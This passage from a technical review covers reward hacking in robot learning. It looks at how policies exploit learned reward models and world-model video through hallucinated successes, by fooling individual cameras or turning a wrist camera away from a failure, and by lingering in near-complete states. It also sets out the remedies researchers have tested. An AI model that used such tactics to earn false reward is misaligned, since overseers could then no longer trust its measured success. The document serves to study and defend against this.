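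With the unnamed objects put back, the drawer policies did as well as those trained on the true reward, in both success and wrong-object failures. Rendering the images again without moving anything didn't help, so the benefit comes from restoring the objects.

The rule in the last row resembles an older idea discussed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which is to discourage side effects by penalising an agent for changing its environment. Here the rule was far too strict. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm and so lost their reward, and the policy largely stopped succeeding. A threshold of 20 mm might have worked better, but the paper reports results only for 1 mm.

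Another simple fix failed. It scores each rollout under two instructions, "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer", and subtracts the second score from the first. Robometer gives successes a higher score when the instruction names the top drawer, so the difference averages −.07 for successes and +.02 for wrong-object failures, and the policy would get more reward for opening the wrong drawer.

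The repair also worked on the physical arm. Three policies trained in the simulator on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often (18.3% against 17.5%). These trials took place after the Robometer trials instead of alternating with them, so a change in the set-up could have contributed to the difference. Still, each of the three policies made fewer wrong-object errors than any of the three Robometer policies.

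### Where the repair stops working

A simulator that can put objects back also has their positions, so for a drawer task an engineer could just reward the measured opening. The re-rendered reward is more useful for tasks such as arranging a table neatly, where success is hard to write as a rule even with every position available. Someone must also specify which simulated objects the instruction refers to, and this is difficult if the task involves objects the instruction doesn't mention. If the robot moves an unmentioned tray and then puts the named cup on it, putting the tray back leaves the cup floating in the air.

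The method also hides damage, so a robot that knocks over a glass while opening the right drawer gets full reward because the glass is upright again in the re-rendered images. The drawer results show a mild sign of this. The share of rollouts that opened the upper drawer, whether or not the task succeeded, rose by 4.7 points under the re-rendered reward, though it rose by 5.0 under the true reward. The method does not address partial states or blocked views, since it leaves the arm and the named object where they were.

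Robots that train in the real world could conceivably use edited camera images instead. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) describes software that finds the objects in a robot's image, identifies the target, and removes, recolours or replaces the others with an image-generating model. The paper uses the edited images to vary the demonstrations from which a policy learns, not to compute a reward. To be used for rewards, the software would have to put a moved object back convincingly in every frame, and any flaw in the edited image could cause new errors in the reward model. The software would also have to work out which object the instruction means, which Robometer failed to do in the drawer scene.

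## What happens when the reward model judges generated video?

Editing camera images would expose the reward model to some generated pixels. Several recent projects go much further and train policies on video in which only the opening frames are real. A *world model*, which is a neural network, takes the latest frames and the robot's next few movements and generates the frames that would follow. The policy responds to these frames with its next movements, and the loop repeats until the video ends. A reward model then scores this video, called an *imagined rollout*.

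Training on generated video saves a lot of robot time and can teach skills that work on a physical robot. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts each rollout from one image and an instruction, generates up to 40 steps, and has GPT-4o judge whether the robot completed the task. On a physical arm, success at putting an eggplant in a sink rose from 4% to 72%, and at putting it in a basket from 8% to 78%. Opening a drawer improved from 40% to 58%, while closing one stayed at 62%. Sharma and colleagues name two risks, wrong verdicts from the VLM and policies that exploit "hallucinated physics", but they measured neither.

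### Two ways to earn false reward

Suppose the gripper closes beside a can and misses it. If the generated video shows the miss and the reward model still outputs "success", the error is in the reward model, as it was when a VLM accepted the nut task too early on ordinary frames. But if the video shows the can rising with the gripper, "success" is the correct verdict on the video, and the reward is still false. A better reward model can't fix this, because the video doesn't show the miss. The policy's movements are the world model's input, so the policy can exploit the error by finding movements that produce a video of success.

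Errors in the generated video and errors in the reward need separate tests. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) presents a world model that outputs frames and a reward together. One test checks whether the last generated frames show the true outcome, and the other checks whether a reward above 0.9 matches that outcome.

World models tend to show a robot succeeding when it would really fail. *VLAW* attributes this to their training data, which consists mostly of demonstrations and contains few failures. It replayed recorded robot movements in its world model and examined 50 clips in which the robot touched something. The real interaction had failed in 20 of them. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations only, the world model generated a success for 11 of those 20. After further training on the policy's own rollouts, which included failures, it did so for just one. It also turned real successes into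 failures slightly more often, in 4 of 30 clips compared with 2 before.

*DreamTrue* (2026) reports the same tendency on 240 movement sequences from four policies. People judged the generated videos, so reward model errors did not affect the results. A line fitted to the baseline world models' results implies that a policy that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's own world model almost removed this bias. Both tests replayed fixed movements, so they show that false successes occur but not that a policy would learn to exploit them.

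There is a theoretical reason to expect that it could. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if some pair of policies exists for which

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

J_true is the expected reward in the real environment, and J_model is the expected reward in the world model under the same reward function. The paper proves that, over any sufficiently rich set of policies, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all the same. The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and it doesn't show that training will find a pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

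A weaker guarantee is available for short horizons. Let δ be the world model's largest error in its next-state probabilities (the total variation distance), and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The two rankings can't contradict each other by more than ε in both directions as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. If the world model's error is 1% per step, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending the horizon about tenfold, to 101 steps, requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01% per step.

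### A grasp that worked only in the video

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one example from its own system. The world model generated video of a successful grasp, but the grasp failed when the robot carried out the movements. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

They give two reasons for such errors. The world model builds each stretch of video on frames it generated earlier, so small mistakes accumulate. And as the policy learns, it makes movements that are rare in the world model's training data.

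Jiang and colleagues address the first problem by generating less video before the decisive moment. They start some imagined rollouts from recorded frames near a task-critical state, such as the point just before a grasp that the policy tends to miss. The world model receives the recording's first frame and the four frames leading up to that point, and continues from there. Choosing the best frame in every recording would be laborious, so they set one starting time per task, based on when the original policy usually gets into difficulty.

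To address the second problem, they pause partway through training, collect new rollouts from the improved policy, and update the world model with them. They tested both remedies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with the simulator standing in for the real world. The table gives success rates on two groups of ten tasks.

| Training | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
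| Before reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 2,500 rollouts of the original policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original rollouts plus 1,000 from the improved policy, no critical-state starts | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| The same 2,500 rollouts, with critical-state starts | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

Starting from critical states adds 2.8 points, and updating the world model with data from the improved policy adds 5.0 points over using the same amount of older data. Most of the gain comes from training in the world model, even without these two changes. Jiang and colleagues give no error margins for these figures, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

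On physical robots, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX Piper arm, with 30 trials per task. These runs used critical-state starts but no mid-training update. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method, reached 64.5% and 18.9%. Jiang and colleagues infer from WMPO's small gain on the Piper that hallucinated video misled the policy. But this inference rests on final success rates, which could differ for many other reasons, including the two methods' different video generators.

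Their training curves are more direct evidence. Success in the generated video kept rising while success in the LIBERO simulator lagged behind, and the two curves agreed better after the world model was updated. Among the world-model papers discussed here, this is the only measurement of learned reward diverging from true reward during training. The paper doesn't quantify the gap or separate errors in the video from errors in the reward model. Different starting points may explain part of the gap, since some imagined rollouts begin near the end of the task, but they can't easily explain why updating the world model narrowed it.

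### Paying less for doubtful video

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the world model fixed and reduces the reward when the model's video looks unreliable. A second network receives eight generated frames, the movements that produced them, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It outputs a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, where higher means less reliable.

To train this network, they generated video for recorded movements and compared it with the real footage. The target score combines four equally weighted measures: similarity of image features, agreement in depth, agreement in motion, and image quality. Once trained, the network no longer needs the real footage. The policy then receives

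R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

where R is the reward model's output and α sets the strength of the reduction.

At α = 0.3, the value used in the main experiments, even a completely hallucinated success keeps 70% of its reward. The training algorithm weakens this reduction further because it normalises each rollout's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight rollouts receive no reward and one is rewarded for a hallucinated success, that rollout's normalised reward is 2.47 whether R̂ is 1, 0.7 or 0.1, because the division cancels the reduction.

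The reduction matters only when the group also contains a more reliable success. Suppose one success has H = 0.1, a more doubtful one has H = 0.8, and the other six rollouts fail. With α = 0.3, the normalised rewards of the two successes are 1.86 and 1.34, so training still reinforces the doubtful one. With α = 1, they are 2.41 and 0.20, so the doubtful success has little influence.

Chen and colleagues tested the hallucination score on 50 short generated clips, including 18 that people had labelled as hallucinated. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of .94 (95% interval .86 to .99). Image quality alone had an AUROC of .31, worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the faithful ones, but image quality makes up a quarter of the network's training target.

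The effect on policies is mixed. These are LIBERO success rates after 200 training steps:

| Task group | Before training | Without hallucination score | With score, α = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

On the Goal tasks, the score made the policy slightly worse at α = 0.3, but α = 1 raised success to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that hallucinations accumulate more on these tasks and need a stronger reduction. Users would have to tune α for each group of tasks, which requires tests outside the world model.

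The middle column has the same final results as their reproduction of Jiang and colleagues' method, so the ablation and the comparison with that method are one piece of evidence. The reproduction omits the mid-training update, but that alone doesn't explain its 49.6% on the Object tasks, because Jiang and colleagues reported 76–77% without the update from almost the same starting success rate. Differences between implementations therefore seem to matter far more here than the hallucination score, which added 2.6 points.

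On a physical G1 robot, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for the reproduced method and 27 for the original policy. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues infer from better final success on some tasks that the score reduced exploitation, but they don't report how often the policies earned reward for false successes, with or without it.

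### Making the judge harder to convince

*VLAW* uses generated video more cautiously. For each type of task, the robot performs 50 real rollouts, which the researchers use to improve the world model. The world model then generates 500 more. A VLM selects those it judges successful, and the policy learns to imitate them along with the real successes. The policy isn't trained to maximise the VLM's score, but it does learn to imitate any failed rollout that the VLM mistakes for a success.

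To limit false positives, the researchers required a probability above 0.8 for "yes". They compared this threshold with direct yes-or-no answers on 40 rollouts that they had labelled by hand:

| Label by hand | Direct answer: success | Direct answer: failure | Threshold 0.8: success | Threshold 0.8: failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success (22) | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure (18) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

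The threshold cut false positives from 8 to 2 but rejected 5 more real successes, so the number of correct verdicts rose only from 25 to 26. The threshold is still better for this use because it reduced the share of failures among accepted rollouts from 35% under the direct rule to 17%, and the world model can easily generate more rollouts to replace the lost successes.

The paper doesn't say whether the 40 rollouts were real or generated. If they were real, the test is weak evidence of how the VLM handles the flaws of generated video. In either case, a threshold can't reliably remove a false success that the world model has rendered convincingly, because the VLM may assign it high confidence.

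After two rounds, average success on five types of real task rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only the real successes reached 75.2% with the same number of real rollouts, so the generated rollouts helped. The researchers didn't train a policy without the threshold, so the threshold's contribution is unknown. They measured false positives only on fixed rollouts and didn't test whether policies learned to produce more false positives.

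A judge can also look for flaws specific to generated video. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) describes instructions for Gemini 3.1 Pro to penalise three of them: an object that moves without firm contact, an object that keeps moving towards the goal after the gripper withdraws, and a goal state that appears after a sudden jump between frames. The model receives all 81 frames and has to give the cause of the outcome before its verdict. These rules can catch visible breaks in cause and effect, but not a smooth, physically plausible video of a grasp that would have missed in reality.

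In that work, the judge's output also determines which generated rollout the planner picks for each scene. Selecting rollouts this way can exploit errors even without training. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection using a physics simulator with deliberate errors instead of a visual judge. In an apple-placing task, raising the number of candidate actions from 5 to 50 increased the predicted reward of the chosen action, while its reward in the accurate simulator fell.

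## Do more cameras prevent exploitation?

A real camera can miss the evidence that a grasp failed, though unlike a world model, it can't show a grasp that never happened. A second camera at another angle can supply some of the missing evidence. It shows distance along the first camera's line of sight, which would probably have exposed the fake grasp of 2017, and it may show what the gripper hides from the first camera.

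Experiments on policies suggest how much this information can matter. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested four policies for following a suture, with and without each of two cameras. Depth errors rose to 40–65% without the side camera, and sideways errors rose to 30–45% without the camera on the arm. In *UniviewVLA* (2026), a third camera raised average success on six tasks with heavy occlusion from 40.0% to 66.3%. On the task with the most heavily occluded switch, success rose only from 4% to 16%, so an extra camera doesn't guarantee a useful view.

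In both cases, the extra images went to the policy. A reward model would also get more evidence from them, but its designers have to decide how to combine the views.

### Averaging separate scores

The simplest method is to score each view on its own and take the mean. *RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) did this with six fixed cameras around a simulated arm that picks up a cube. An image–text similarity model compares each image with a description of the current stage, such as "a robot gripper lifting a red cube between its fingers", and the policy receives the mean of the six scores.

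Scores from different cameras often differ. In one published frame, six images of the same instant receive substantially different scores, with a mean of −0.453 on a scale from −1 to 0. The gripper can hide the cube from one camera, while a wide view loses the details of contact. In the two rollouts that Ateş and colleagues plotted, the mean varied more smoothly than the score from the wide view alone.

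Two of the six cameras look from almost the same direction, at 132° and 135° around the scene and 11° apart in elevation. An obstacle that blocks one will often block the other, so the six views may not be independent, and the mean across cameras counts that direction twice.

Averaging cameras can also give worse results than using the best one alone. Tu and colleagues tested the original Robometer on 30 rollouts of a simulated cube-picking task. With the best camera alone, its scores correlated with progress at .788. Averaging that camera with the worst one reduced the correlation to .434, and averaging all five cameras gave .501. Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view doesn't reliably help. On a peg-insertion task, it gave a correlation of .646, compared with .743 for equal weights.

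### Six cameras, three rules

The minimum or the median can replace the mean when combining scores from several cameras. The table compares all three for five invented rollouts, each scored from six cameras.

| Rollout | Six scores | Mean | Minimum | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure that fools one camera | one 1.0, five 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Failure that fools four cameras | four 1.0, two 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
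| Success hidden from one camera | one 0.1, five 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Success visible to only one camera | one 0.9, five 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Failure that only one camera reveals | one 0.1, five 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the mean across cameras, each camera the policy fools raises it by 0.15, so the policy can learn the trick one camera at a time. The median doesn't rise when the policy fools one or two cameras, but it reaches 0.55 at three and 1.0 at four. The minimum doesn't rise until the policy has fooled all six.

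Even an increase of 0.15 can mislead training because, as with hallucinated successes, normalising rewards within a group can cancel the difference in size between a small increase and a large one. If all the other rollouts score 0.10, one that fools a single camera counts as much as a real success would. Averaging across cameras therefore offers little protection early in training, when there may be no real successes to outscore a false one.

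Taking the lowest of the cameras' scores makes the reward harder to exploit but rejects many real successes. If each of six cameras independently misses 10% of successes, the policy gets no credit for 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% of them, because at least one camera misses each of those. The policy may instead learn to avoid blocking the cameras with its arm.

The third and fifth rows of the table contain the same six scores, although one rollout succeeded and the other failed. A rule can separate them only if it also uses information about what each camera could see. If blocked views were marked "cannot tell" instead of scored, the minimum of the remaining scores would be 0.9 for the hidden success and still 0.1 for the revealed failure. But the policy could then gain by blocking the one camera that reveals the failure. To prevent this, the rule would also have to withhold the reward until certain cameras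 have a clear view of the result.

### Judging all views together

A reward model can also receive all the images at once and give a single score. In principle, it can then use the side view for depth and ignore a wrist view that shows only the gripper.

Tu and colleagues adapted Robometer to work this way. The original model processes each image using only what comes before it in the sequence, so it processes the first camera's frame without information from the second. Their version can also use the other frames from the same instant.

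It also receives the cameras' geometry. For each small region of an image, the model gets six numbers that describe a line of sight: its direction d and the product m = c × d, where c is the camera's position. For two such lines,

d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂ = 0

exactly when they meet or run parallel. Any other value means that the two image regions can't show the same point. A value of zero doesn't prove that they do, since an obstacle may block one line before it reaches the other.

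They then tested the model on a physical Franka arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. The three tasks were placing a cup on a plate of the same colour, picking up a cup, and stacking two cups. The errors below are average differences between predicted and labelled progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. All four rows use models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

| Cameras | Mean error |
| --- | --- |
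| Fixed camera only | .104 |
| Wrist camera only | .107 |
| Both, scores averaged | .103 |
| Both, judged together with camera geometry | .081 |

Adding a second camera and averaging across the views barely changed the error, while processing the views jointly reduced it by about a fifth. Most of the benefit may come from sharing information between the views. In a simulated cube-picking task, a joint model without geometry had an error of .049. Changing how the model shared information between views and training it for longer cut the error to .037, and adding geometry cut it to .034.

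These figures are weak evidence about exploitation, though, because the real recordings contain only successful demonstrations, labelled by elapsed time, and edited versions in which the video reverses, freezes or briefly steps back. None shows a gripper missing a cup. Tu and colleagues also ran each training comparison only once and haven't trained a policy on the scores.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did test real failures. Their reward model compares two moments in a rollout, using a front view and two wrist views of each, and estimates how much progress the robot made between them. They recorded 180 rollouts of stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk. A third succeeded, a third succeeded partly and a third failed, so guessing the outcome would be right about 33% of the time.

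| Reward model | Correct of 180 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robo-Dopamine, several views | 167 | 92.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine, one view | 151 | 83.9% |
| GVL | 67 | 37.2% |
| VLAC-2B | 61 | 33.9% |

The extra views cut the number of errors from 29 to 13. The results give only the number of correct labels, so it is unclear how many of the avoided errors were false successes. Some may have been other mistakes, such as confusing a partial success with a complete failure.

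Tan and colleagues attribute the poor results of GVL and VLAC, two earlier progress models, mainly to their single camera view. They argue that when a hand covers a block, single-view models lose track of it and their progress estimates become noisy. The test counts a rollout as a success only if the final estimate exceeds 0.8 and the average over the last third exceeds 0.6. A model whose estimates alternate between 0.9 and 0.3 in the last third would fail because they average only 0.6.

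Occlusion may explain some of the errors, but the single view can't be the main cause, because the paper's own model reached 83.9% with one view under the same rule. The models also differ in training data and size. And because the thresholds are fixed, a model that orders the frames correctly but gives low scores throughout would also fail.

Their prompt includes a useful rule for when camera views disagree. Any view showing a failure that rules out success, such as a bad grasp, overrides the others. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model should report no change. This resembles taking the minimum across views, except that the model can ignore a camera with no useful view. The comparison of one view with several doesn't show how much this rule contributes or how reliably the model follows it.

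A model that receives several views may still rely mostly on one. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six policies that use an external camera and a wrist camera, and five of them were more sensitive to disruption of the wrist view. It also tested contradictory views, and cautions that a policy can succeed without resolving the contradiction. If a reward model has the same weakness, a policy may be able to exploit it by fooling only the camera the model relies on most. Tan and colleagues tried to prevent this reliance by randomly hiding some of the cameras during training.

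### What happens when policies train on several views?

Higher accuracy on recorded rollouts doesn't show that a policy will find fewer ways to exploit the reward model. A direct test would train the same policy with one reward camera and with several, then count the failures that the reward model scores as successes. None of the works discussed here includes this test, but a few come close.

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind the drawer experiments) varied the reward cameras for simulated humanoid robots. A video–text model scores how well short clips match a task description. A second network learns to predict these scores from the robot's state, and its output supplements the true task reward. The table gives average true returns out of a maximum of 1,000.

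| Task | Worst single camera | Best single camera | Four cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 568 | 875 | 749 |
| Slide | 560 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit (hard version) | 452 | 724 | 757 |

The paper reports a gain of 96 to 98 points on the last three tasks from using four cameras instead of the single camera at 90°. Compared with the best single camera, four cameras scored 77 points higher on sliding and 33 higher on sitting, but 126 lower on running. Results also varied widely between the three training runs for each setting. Still, four cameras always beat the worst single camera, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which view is best.

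The experiment doesn't measure exploitation. The policies also received the true task reward, so exploiting the video model would often have lowered that reward. A low return doesn't show whether the policy exploited the video model or just performed badly.

In a ten-task comparison with VLMs as the only reward, adding the wrist camera's view to the external one lowered success. Based on this comparison, Schroeder and colleagues used only the external camera for GPT-5 and Gemini. On the physical robot, these models sometimes described several robots when given a combined image of the two views. Schroeder and colleagues' own model, SOLE-R1, had learned to read such combined images and used both views in the real-robot experiments. A second camera may therefore help only if the reward model can interpret its view.

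Ateş and colleagues found that training failed to converge with either one camera or six when a single description covered the whole task. It succeeded with six cameras and a separate description for each stage. They didn't report results for separate descriptions with one camera, so the contribution of the extra cameras is unknown. The simulator also gave a bonus for true success and, in the first version, used the distance between the gripper and the cube to choose the description, so the policy didn't depend on the images alone.

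The clearest sign that several cameras aren't enough is an ablation in *Robo-Dopamine*. On three real tasks, policies trained with the full method succeeded in 85.0% of trials. When the researchers changed how they converted progress into reward, success fell to 41.3%. *Robo-Dopamine* reports that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there.

The full method adds γΦ′ − Φ to a reward for completing the task, where Φ and Φ′ are the estimated progress before and after a step. Over a long rollout, the discounted sum of these terms is −Φ₀, whatever the policy does. The more obvious choice, Φ′ − Φ, has the discounted sum

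−Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

which pays the policy for every step it spends in a state with high estimated progress. Several views can make the estimate more accurate, but an almost finished task should get a high estimate from any angle. Even the full method can reward a false success, because it treats the task as complete once estimated progress reaches 0.95.

A proper test could build on the drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues. Researchers would train policies with one, two and six reward cameras, and count the rollouts that the reward model scores as successes but the simulator records as failures. They could also keep one camera out of training. If scores rise on the training cameras but not on the held-out camera, the policy has probably learned to fool the reward model from particular views.

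### Errors that every camera shares

More cameras remove errors that depend on the viewpoint, but if the same reward model scores every view, errors it makes in all of them remain. Even clear views may not be enough, as with the grapes in FailBench.

Suppose the model accepts a fraction s of failures from every angle. For the remaining failures, each camera is independently fooled with probability q. The chance that all n cameras accept a failure is

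s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

With s = 5% and q = 20%, this is 24% for one camera, 8.8% for two and 5.0% for six. Adding cameras beyond the second helps little. Training could then raise the remaining 5%, since these failures still earn full reward.

Disagreement between estimates can warn of an error only if the estimates fail in different ways. Tan and colleagues use such a check, though it compares two ways of measuring progress instead of two cameras. One estimate starts from the beginning of the task and the other works back from the goal. The greater their relative difference Δ, the less weight w a new estimate gets:

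w = exp(−αΔ²)

Here Δ is the difference between the two estimates divided by their mean. With α = 20, the value used in simulation, estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 get a weight of about 0.001. If both estimates are wrong and equal 0.9, the weight is 1 and the error is not reduced. This can easily happen because both estimates come from the same network. Using a different reward model for each camera might reduce shared errors, but models trained on similar data can still have the same weaknesses.

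Extra views are also unlikely to help when the reward model misinterprets the instruction. Robometer identifies the task as opening a drawer but not which drawer Luo and colleagues specified, and a second camera would only show the wrong drawer from another angle. Camera geometry might help Tu and colleagues' adapted version of Robometer tell the drawers apart by position, but their tests include no wrong-object failures.

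The policy also controls where a wrist camera points, so it can learn to turn the camera away from a failure or bring the gripper so close to an object that the image suggests a grasp. According to the prompt in *Robo-Dopamine*, wrist views often override the others on whether a grasp is valid. This makes sense for ordinary recordings, because wrist cameras show the fingers best, but during policy training it gives great influence to a view that the policy can manipulate. A more cautious rule would let the wrist view rule out a success but require a fixed camera to confirm one.

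### Cost and calibration

Scoring six views separately takes six times as many model queries, which is slow with a large VLM. Schroeder and colleagues measured about 9 seconds per frame for GPT-5, 8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1 for SOLE-R1. At that rate, GPT-5 needs about three minutes to score one view of a 20-frame rollout. Six views would take about 18 minutes of model time, although the queries for different cameras could run in parallel.

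*MVR* avoids this overhead by rendering only one in nine rollouts, each from a single randomly chosen camera. Over many rollouts, the reward still reflects all four viewpoints because MVR's second network computes it from the robot's state. A reward model that scores each real rollout from its images would still have only one view of that rollout.

Joint processing moves much of the computation to training. Tan and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for about 14 days on 128 H100 processors, and they say its slow responses can delay reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues adapted Robometer to a simulated task in about 3.6 hours on one RTX 5090, but each new task requires its own adapted model.

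Their method also requires calibrated cameras, meaning the software must know each camera's position, direction and lens properties. A 1° error in a camera's direction shifts its line of sight by about 1.7 cm at a distance of 1 m, which is nearly as large as a 2 cm gap between a toy and the towel below it. Tu and colleagues haven't tested how such errors affect their model. Averaging separate scores needs no calibration, but bumping a camera can still move the task out of its view.

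The images must also come from the same moment. If a gripper moves at 20 cm per second and one camera lags by a tenth of a second, the two views show it in positions 2 cm apart. *LIBERO-VPro* found that outdated images from one camera strongly reduced the success of policies that expected synchronised views.

Software can generate a missing view instead of a physical camera capturing it. The policy in *UniviewVLA* reached 73.3% on the occlusion tasks with automatically selected views generated by a world model, compared with 66.3% with a third physical camera. But a generated view is a prediction of what the hidden side looks like. If the gripper hides a missed grasp from every real camera, the generated view may show the reward model a successful one.

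## Does training the reward model on failures in advance help?

If a reward model makes an error from every camera angle, the model itself has to change. One way is to include failures in its training data before policy training begins. Robot datasets contain few failures because most researchers record demonstrations for policies to imitate.

If every training video shows a success and has the top grade of 5, a reward model can reach zero training error by outputting 5 for everything. It can also ignore the instruction, because every video matches the instruction it is paired with. Progress labels that rise from 0 to 1 within each video rule out a constant output, but a model can still fit them by tracking elapsed time.

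### Turning successes into failures

Lee and colleagues started from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of successful robot demonstrations, and made failures from it in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. A VLM describes the video in detail, and a language model proposes instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" counts as partial progress and "clean the pot on the stove" as no success. A final VLM check discards instructions that don't fit the video or the proposed grade. The second way keeps the instruction and cuts the video off early.

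They added RoboArena, a set of real policy rollouts that people had graded, which brought the total to 45,072 training examples. To test the recipe, they trained the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward on three versions of the data. The errors are average distances from the correct grade on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original Qwen3-VL-4B) | 1.032 | .929 |
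| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | .797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | .813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | .845 | .806 |

Adding successful demonstrations without matching failures made the model worse than no training at all. The model improved on RoboArena, where it had real failures to learn from, but probably overrated failures everywhere else.

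The last two rows are weaker evidence for artificial failures than they appear, because the test examples outside RoboArena came from the same relabelling and cutting process as the training failures, followed by a human check. The model was therefore tested on the kinds of failure it had been trained on. On RoboArena's natural failures, training on artificial ones made almost no difference.

The policy results are more encouraging. With RoboReward-8B as the reward, success rose from 5% to 50% on the toy monkey task and from 10% to 80% on the drawer task. These results are much closer to those with human labels than the results with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 were. Lee and colleagues didn't train policies with the versions that lacked artificial failures, so it is unknown how much those failures contributed.

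### Learning from comparisons

Grading a failure is hard. If a robot carries a marker most of the way to a pen holder and drops it, has it made 60% progress or none? Liang and colleagues avoid the question by training Robometer to compare videos as well as score them. Given two videos and an instruction, the network outputs a number z, and

P(first video is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training error is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A failed rollout needs no progress label for this, because it only has to rank below a success. The comparisons come from three sources:

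- Two attempts at the same task, where one went better than the other. Collections of mixed quality supply about 140,000 of the million or so training videos, and nearly three quarters of those 140,000 come from simulators.
- Two videos of different tasks, with an instruction that belongs to only one of them. The matching video counts as better, and the other gets a progress label of 0 at every frame.
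- A successful video and a rewound version of it, which runs forward and then backward. The progress labels fall during the backward part.

Only the first source needs real or simulated failures. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

A policy's reward comes from Robometer's progress and success outputs. Comparisons affect the reward only by changing the network that these outputs share with the comparison output. To test whether this works, Liang and colleagues trained models on 1,709 successful demonstrations from the LIBERO simulator, first with progress labels only and then with comparisons. For a third model, they added 1,929 failures. They repeated the experiment with their full dataset and tested those models on new recordings from several laboratories.

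The results use three measures. *Time correlation* is the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos. *Rank correlation* (Kendall's τ) is the share of rollout pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. The *gap* is the average final score of successes minus that of failures.

| Training | LIBERO-90: time correlation | LIBERO-90: rank correlation | LIBERO-90: gap | New recordings: rank correlation | New recordings: gap |
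| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels only | .96 | .63 | .11 | .31 | .08 |
| Plus comparisons | .90 | .74 | .22 | .54 | .24 |
| Plus failed rollouts | .98 | .92 | .46 | .64 | .32 |

The first model follows successful videos almost perfectly but scores a success only .11 higher than a failure. Testing it on demonstrations alone would miss this problem. If there are no ties, a rank correlation of .63 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order, and .92 means that 96% are.

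The jump to .92 probably overstates the benefit of failures. Liang and colleagues made the LIBERO failures for both the training and test tasks by replaying demonstrations with random noise added to the movements, so a model could score well partly by recognising shaky motion. On the new recordings, failed rollouts helped less, and two thirds of the increase in the gap came from comparisons that needed no failures.

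The training method matters as well as the data. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's dataset, it reached a rank correlation of .55 on the new recordings, compared with .50 and .47 for the two RoboReward models.

They also used the three LIBERO models as rewards for policies on two tasks, and the policies learned fastest from the model trained with failures. But they chose tasks that policies eventually solve almost every time with a plain success reward, so the experiment compares learning speed, not exploitation. The closest thing to a test of exploitation is still Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with SOLE-R1, in which policies exploited a version trained without real failures much more often than the full model.

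### Collecting failures for one task

A reward model for a single task needs far fewer examples, and an engineer can choose them to match the mistakes the policy is likely to make. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained robots to insert parts such as memory modules and used a separate success classifier for each part. Before policy training, an operator steered the robot through short rollouts and held down a button whenever the part was correctly in place. Frames recorded with the button down counted as successes, and all others counted as failures. Each classifier learned from about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures.

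The operator deliberately records *hard negatives*, which are failures that look like successes, such as a module that is only partly inserted, sits at an angle, or touches the wrong slot. If all the failures showed the module far from the slot, the classifier could separate them from successes by checking whether the module was near the slot. A policy could then earn the reward by holding the module there.

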